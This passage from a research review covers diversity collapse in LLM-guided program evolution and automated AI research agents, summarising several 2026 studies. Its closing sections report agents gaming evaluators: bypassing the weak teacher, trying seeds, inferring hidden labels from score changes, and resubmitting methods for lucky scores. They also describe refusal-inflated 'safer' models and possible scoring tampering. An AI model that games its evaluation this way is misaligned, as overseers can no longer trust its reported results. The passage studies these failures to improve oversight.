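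m = 0.85 × previous m + 0.15 × R

The loop intervenes when m falls below 0.001, so an island whose momentum was almost zero can continue for about 17 more steps after closing a tenth of the gap. One way to intervene is to backtrack, which returns the island to an earlier state, usually one from near the start, and deletes everything since then from the model's context. This removes the programs and notes that were leading the model back to the same idea.

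The other option is to import material from another island. The choice depends on how much of its original gap each island has closed. If a stuck island has closed 30% and its only neighbour 80%, PACEvolve's weights give a 90% chance of importing. If both have closed 10%, the chance of backtracking is 99%, since neither has made much progress. If both have closed 90%, the chance of importing is 99%. Importing in this last case combines two strong solutions, but it can also end the separation between the islands.

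One test was to recover an equation for an oscillating system from data. Every method ran ten times for 1,000 steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the error, so −6 means an error of one millionth and lower is better.

| Method | Best run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| CodeEvolve | −7.26 | −4.97 | −3.99 |
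| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

The second island hardly changed the best and worst runs, but it helped more runs do well. Three of the ten reached an error below 10⁻⁸.

Managing the context, the first component added, improved the average and the best runs, but some runs still got stuck because the loop never deletes its best idea, even when that idea is a dead end. Adding backtracking kept runs from getting stuck but made the best ones slightly worse, because it took steps away from refining ideas that were already working. Adding transfer between islands as well clearly improved the average, and runs still didn't get stuck.

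PACEvolve also shortened a training run for a small language model from 142.8 to 140.2 seconds. Earlier work had cut that run from about 2,700 seconds.

### Training the model that proposes ideas

In PACEvolve the language model stays fixed, so its biases do too. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng et al., 2026) trains a small model during the search to propose and choose ideas, while a stronger fixed model writes the code. This turns the loop into reinforcement learning, which brings back the risk that the model itself will collapse onto a single strategy.

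Early in the run, the training signal credits each of eight candidates for beating the group's average, which rewards many reasonable ideas. Later, credit goes increasingly to candidates that raise the best score in a subset of four. The best of the eight wins in 35 of the 70 possible subsets and the three worst never win, so the later signal concentrates on a few candidates.

Using the best-of-four signal from the start narrowed the model's output too soon. On a task of balancing work between processors, its entropy fell from about 1.0 to below 0.4. With the changing signal, entropy stayed higher, and the model reached nearly the best possible result in half the steps PACEvolve needed without training. On predicting the effects of protein mutations, the larger of the two models tested scored 0.649 with the changing signal and between 0.617 and 0.622 with three other training methods. The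 experiments were too expensive to repeat, so some of that lead could be due to chance.

### When greedy search does as well

Exploring several approaches leaves fewer evaluations for each. If a loop divides 1,000 evaluations evenly among ten islands and only one island has the best approach, that approach gets 100. If it needs 200 to tune, the loop will end before tuning is complete, while a greedy search that happened to start with that approach would finish.

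Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a fully greedy loop that stores only one program. Each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. With a 20-billion-parameter open model, the loop set a record among published methods for packing 26 circles into a square, in under five hours on eight GPUs. It also beat AlphaEvolve's result on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, with a bound of 0.38090 compared with 0.38092 (lower is better). They tried a range of mechanisms for encouraging variety and found none necessary.

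The greedy loop did less well on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of numbers. It reached 1.110 in its second round and never improved, while AlphaEvolve had reached 1.158. The loop may have been stuck on one approach, but the other methods Beck and colleagues tried with the same model reached the same best score, so the model could have been the limit.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) removed selection from the search in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. One baseline asks the model for independent programs and returns the best. The other, which is sequential, shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. With a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems, the independent baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the sequential one did so on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once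 per problem, so the counts could change with more runs.

If very strong selection and no selection can both compete with elaborate archives, how a loop chooses parents probably matters little on these problems. This is likely because a capable model can replace the whole approach in one rewrite, so the search does not depend on a chain of weak intermediate programs surviving.

The problem formulation and the prompt mattered more. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one problem to allow a wider class of solutions, every method improved its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

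These problems have exact scores, which suits greedy search. With a noisy evaluator, a mediocre program can get a lucky score and then block better ones, particularly in a loop like Hill Sampling that never rescores its current program. Larger archives don't solve this, because more candidates mean more chances for a lucky score. Gideoni and colleagues saw this effect when they evolved programs that combine several model calls to answer competition questions. Three evaluations per program were too few, and the winning programs did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote. They recommend evaluating in stages, with extra evaluations going only to the candidates that still look good.

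## Automated research agents

Machine-learning research is a loop of attempts and scores, and language-model agents can now run much of it. An agent edits the code that trains a model, runs the training, reads the score and decides what to try next. In most of the last section's problems, the score was the goal itself, such as a tighter packing of circles. In research, the score usually stands in for something broader. A researcher may want a model that reasons well, but the loop measures only accuracy on one set of questions, so an edit can raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

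### Different lines of code, the same idea

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran such a loop on four tasks: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, fine-tuning another on GSM8K problems, and improving the prompts of a fixed model. The setup follows *autoresearch*, a short script that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits, each trial ran for up to five minutes on one GPU, and the loop kept an edit if it improved the metric by more than the noise.

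To measure variety of text, they counted how many characters differed between pairs of recently accepted edits. To measure variety of meaning, they clustered one-sentence descriptions of the edits by similarity. They also sorted the edits into nine kinds, such as changes to the optimiser, the architecture or the data, and computed the entropy of the distribution across kinds.

Over 500 iterations, the variety of text hardly changed on any task, while the number of active clusters fell by 50% to 70%. On the instruction task, the effective number of edit types fell from 5.8 at iteration 30 to 3.3 at iteration 300. By iteration 200 of the pretraining task, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. In one run, an edit at iteration 257 lengthened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, from 200 steps to 240, and another at iteration 289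 shortened it to 220. A monitor that compared only the text would have counted these as two different edits.

He and colleagues trace the narrowing to three causes. The first is biased mutation, in which the model proposes familiar kinds of edits more often. The second is selection, in which small adjustments pass the acceptance test more often because they tend to help a little, while a new architecture often makes the score worse at first. The third is positive frequency dependence, in which the list of accepted edits goes into the next prompt and the model imitates it.

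Suppose 40% of proposals are small adjustments and 10% are new architectures, and the loop accepts 30% of the adjustments and 10% of the architectures. Accepted edits then favour adjustments by 12 to 1. If the model copies that ratio in its next proposals, the ratio among accepted edits rises to 36 to 1. This can happen even if architectures gain more per attempt. If an accepted adjustment gains 1 unit and an accepted architecture gains 5, the average gain per attempt is 0.3 units for adjustments and 0.5 for architectures.

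### Gains that stay inside the loop

By iteration 300, the gains on the metric inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on held-out measures. On the mathematics task, for example, accuracy rose by 11.7 points on the GSM8K questions that guided the loop, but by only 4.5 and 4.4 points on two other reasoning tests.

Even a real improvement may not carry over fully to a different test, so He and colleagues measured how much of the gain normally does. For 12 changes that published work had already shown to be useful, 93% of the gain carried over on average. The figure was 11% for eight changes designed to help only on the loop's own test, and 38% to 49% for the loop's edits. In a single run of 1,000 iterations on the instruction task, it fell to 31%, so more time made the problem worse.

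As a baseline, He and colleagues replaced the model's proposals with random picks from 200 edits that the model had written at the start. The gains inside the loop were only about half as large, but 74% to 81% of them carried over to the held-out evaluation. Together, these figures imply that random picks achieved between 81% and 98% of the full loop's held-out gain, depending on the task. Most of the extra gain from letting the model learn from its results was therefore on the loop's own metric.

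### What each part of the remedy did

The paper's remedy has three parts:

- Reweighting draws eight candidate edits and picks one with probability inversely proportional to how common its kind has been among the last 20 accepted edits. If half of those were schedule changes and one was a data change, a new data change gets ten times the weight of a new schedule change.
- A memory stores descriptions of the last 200 accepted edits and rejects candidates that closely resemble one of them.
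- A gate compares the gain inside the loop with the gain on a held-out measure every ten iterations. If the gap is too wide, it returns the code to the last version that passed.

The other baselines were a higher sampling temperature, a written reflection before each step, early stopping based on the held-out measure, and versions of R-Diverse's penalty and Prism's bonus, which the section on self-play describes. The eighth was the gate on its own. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

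| Method | Gain inside the loop, relative to the plain loop | Share of the gain that carried over | Clusters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 100% | 44% | 68% |
| Higher temperature | 94% | 46% | 61% |
| R-Diverse's penalty | 90% | 56% | 39% |
| Prism's bonus | 95% | 59% | 34% |
| Early stopping | 91% | 62% | 66% |
| Reweighting only | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| Memory only | 98% | 61% | 39% |
| Gate only | 95% | 67% | 55% |
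| Reweighting and memory | 99% | 71% | 28% |
| All three parts | 98% | 79% | 21% |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 changed little. He et al. argue that a higher temperature varies the edits within each kind more than it changes which kinds the model prefers.

The gate did more than any other single component to make gains carry over, but neither it nor early stopping prevented most of the collapse. Overfitting and collapse are therefore partly separate problems. However, reweighting and memory together made gains carry over better and reduced collapse more than the gate did, without using held-out scores. This is good evidence that variety itself helped the gains carry over.

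The paper's theory predicted that reweighting would preserve more clusters than the memory. Instead, the memory preserved more, perhaps because it rejects edits using the same kind of text embedding that defines the clusters. This overlap could bias the cluster counts, but it doesn't affect the carry-over figures.

Since the gate uses held-out scores, the loop could gradually overfit to those too. He and colleagues therefore ran a final test that no part of the loop had used. On that test, 74% of the gain carried over with the full remedy and 41% without it. The remedy added about 1.4% to the running time on the instruction task.

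### Nine agents with and without directions

A single agent can get stuck in its own habits, but a team could in principle divide the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this at Anthropic with teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

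The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences.

Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared findings and code through a forum. In one team, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The other team got no directions. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, and the researchers tracked the entropy of the agents' distribution across those families at any given time, which can't exceed 3.17 bits with nine agents.

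The undirected agents soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, and the entropy of their choices collapsed. The directed agents continued to use a wide range of methods, and their team scored 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours. The undirected team scored just under 0.69, almost triple the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

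The difference is large, but each condition had only one team. The agents in a team read one another's findings, so nine agents provide closer to one independent observation than nine.

The directed team's high score also overstates how widely its methods work. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences too crudely for the method to work, and they tried only one method, so the failure is weak evidence about the others. Still, keeping a team's ideas varied did not guarantee a method that works on other models and data.

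### A follow-up in which directions did not help

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each train a small model to avoid one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or compliance with jailbreaks. The agents optimised for three to five benchmarks at once and never saw another benchmark that was held out. Across ten kinds of behaviour, they proposed 1,601 methods.

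Most teams converged on one training method. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Anthropic notes that these were mostly methods the research literature already favoured, which the agents improved over many rounds. The convergence was reversible on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, where the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation when it began to score better.

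The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours, so convergence was compatible with real progress. It is harder to say what the teams missed. On average, they reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner infer that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But average variety declined only slightly over the runs, and almost any search makes its largest gains early. If the scores of 150 methods were drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, the best score in the first quarter (38 methods) would on average be 98% as high as the best of all 150.

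Two extra runs give a better test of what the agents lost by converging. In these runs, a judge ruled out obvious methods by approving only proposals that it rated as surprising. Scores on the loop's own benchmarks were as good as before on power seeking and better on sycophancy. In separate conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the unusual method for sycophancy was less safe. By converging, the agents had therefore missed a safer method for power seeking but avoided a less safe one for sycophancy, although each comparison rests on a single run.

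The study also included 30 runs that each started from one of 30 ideas written by experienced safety researchers. These runs did about as well as 30 runs without human directions. The comparison does not test the effect of variety, since all five agents in a team received the same idea. It also does not show that human ideas are useless, because every team began by reviewing human-written papers.

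A second experiment, on jailbreaks, did test variety. Seven teams received no idea, seven received one shared idea, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent. The teams without ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error. Teams with five different ideas started with an effective number of 3.7 method families, compared with 2.8 for teams with a shared idea. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team had an effective number of about 1.3.

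### Why the two studies disagree

The clearest difference is that the directed agents stayed spread out in the first study but converged almost at once in the follow-up. The follow-up therefore tested a varied start rather than lasting variety. The agents may have converged because each received one specific method, with permission to abandon it after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. An agent with a vague direction can try many methods without leaving that direction.

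The problems may also differ in how likely agents are to choose the best methods. On sycophancy, the literature already contained a method that worked well, so a team lost little by converging on it. On weak-to-strong supervision, known methods scored 0.23, and the best methods may have belonged to families that the agents rarely choose. If such a family makes up 2% of an undirected team's ideas, it gets four of 200 attempts. If one of nine agents works on it throughout, it gets about 22, enough to improve a rough first version.

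Some of the disagreement could also be due to chance, because the first study compared only two teams. Running several teams on each problem, and keeping their directions in place until the end, would distinguish between these explanations.

### Shared findings

Agents that share a forum can all copy the current leader, so one early success can set the direction for the whole team. *Islands* in program evolution limit such copying, but sharing may also help research. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the team closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. The difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence that sharing helps.

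Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, followed two agents, one based on Claude and one on Gemini, through 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Both saw the same leaderboard. The entropy of the configurations they tried was 2.8 after about 400 experiments, fell to 0.8 after 800 and rose to 3.8 after 1,800. Entropy fell as the search settled on V-JEPA 2, a model that extracts features from video. This was largely a sound choice, since the 100 best results all used it.

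Li credits the recovery to instructions in the prompts that required some variety. However, the second agent became active after about 1,500 ideas and at first explored differently, so its arrival could explain part of the rise. The difference between the two agents' choices then shrank from 0.48 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 0.69, which fits the idea that a shared leaderboard leads agents to make more similar choices. The exact figures may be unreliable because most experiments lacked a dependable record of which agent proposed them, and bugs corrupted the scores of thousands of experiments.

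Conversation between agents can have a similar effect. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 topics and write research proposals. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the effective number of distinct ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, though the total rose from about 3.1 to 3.3. The fall per agent is partly arithmetic, because each discussion produces one proposal regardless of group size.

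Comparisons between ways of organising a discussion are stronger evidence. Ideas started out most varied when agents wrote them down before seeing anyone else's. Splitting the group into subgroups restored some variety midway and kept the agents criticising one another's ideas for longer. Groups of agents playing early-career researchers had an effective number of 8.1, compared with 4.7 for groups playing experts from different fields, although judges rated the experts' proposals slightly higher.

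Keeping agents apart does not by itself make any one of them explore more. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) examined independent runs that began from the same state with the same model. Each run tended to stay within one region of similar solutions, which the paper calls an idea basin, and the runs levelled off at very different scores. Running several agents separately and comparing their results at the end therefore protects against an unlucky early choice. The paper's fork-and-flush intervention helps a run move to another basin.

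Training the agent on its results can narrow its ideas further. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning, using the measured success of its research ideas as the reward. The model converged on simple ideas that raised the average reward but did not improve the best result. An evolutionary search with fixed models clearly beat the baseline solutions.

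Even so, a team with few ideas can achieve a lot. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had 104 hours to turn a raw four-billion-parameter model into a general assistant. Within the first hour, all four were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples. They tested few alternatives, and those scored lower. Yet the model's score on a test suite that the agents did not know about rose from 9.2 to 48.2, slightly above the 47.9 of the developer's own trained version. Its score on the tests that guided the agents rose from 15.9 to 67.3. The paper nevertheless describes the small number of ideas as the clearest limit on what the team could do.

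### When a flaw in the evaluator is the best strategy

Selection favours whatever scores highest, including methods that exploit mistakes in the scoring. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study found several such methods. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which also bypassed the teacher. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest, or used changes in their scores to work out hidden test labels. The researchers had predicted none of these shortcuts. They disqualified the entries that used them and patched the environment, but the agents then found new shortcuts.

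If honest methods score 0.6 and a shortcut scores 0.9, the shortcut's share of attempts grows from 1% to 99% in about 31 units of time under the replicator equation. That is a third of the time needed in the first section, where the better strategy led by only 0.1. The random checker errors behind the J threshold affect all wrong answers equally, but an agent can look for errors and reuse the ones it finds. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of finding a shortcut, the chance that at least one attempt finds it is 39% after 100 attempts and 98% after 800. An agent that finds it can then share it with the whole team through a forum.

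Agents can exploit a flaw in an evaluator without breaking any rules. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had twelve agents train a 32-billion-parameter model to behave more safely in ten respects. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. The highest-scoring version, at 48.0, failed this check, and the best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much, so without the check the loop would have selected for refusal.

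### What variety can and cannot do about it

Keeping a variety of methods leaves honest ones available after an agent discovers a flaw in the evaluator, but it does not lower the raw score for exploiting the flaw. If the loop divides each score by the method's share of attempts, the shortcut above settles at 60% of attempts and the honest methods at 40%. A team that then publishes the method with the highest raw score still publishes the shortcut, as it would if only 1% of attempts used it. A wider search may even find the flaw sooner, and a bonus for rarity rewards the first agent to exploit it.

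Variety helps more with the milder problem that He and colleagues studied, in which many small edits each fit the metric a little too closely. Spreading the edits across more kinds raised the share of the gain that carried over, even with no held-out score to guide the loop. Variety can also help people notice a flaw. If one family of methods scores far above the rest inside the loop but no better on a held-out measure, that family is worth inspecting.

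That comparison works only if the held-out measure does not share the flaw. Wen and colleagues had set aside mathematics problems from a different source and harder coding problems from the same source, but the shortcuts worked on both sets too. They recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

Using varied evaluators addresses the flaw more directly. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related held-out benchmarks, it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. The main experiments instead used the geometric mean over several benchmarks, which is zero if any of them fails to improve, so a shortcut has to work on all of them. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of three gaps scores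 zero, while one that closes 40% of each scores 40%.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also used a second model to search the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Two-thirds of these attempts were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, and one of them reached the top three on its leaderboard. None became a method that the study reported. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that agents more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.
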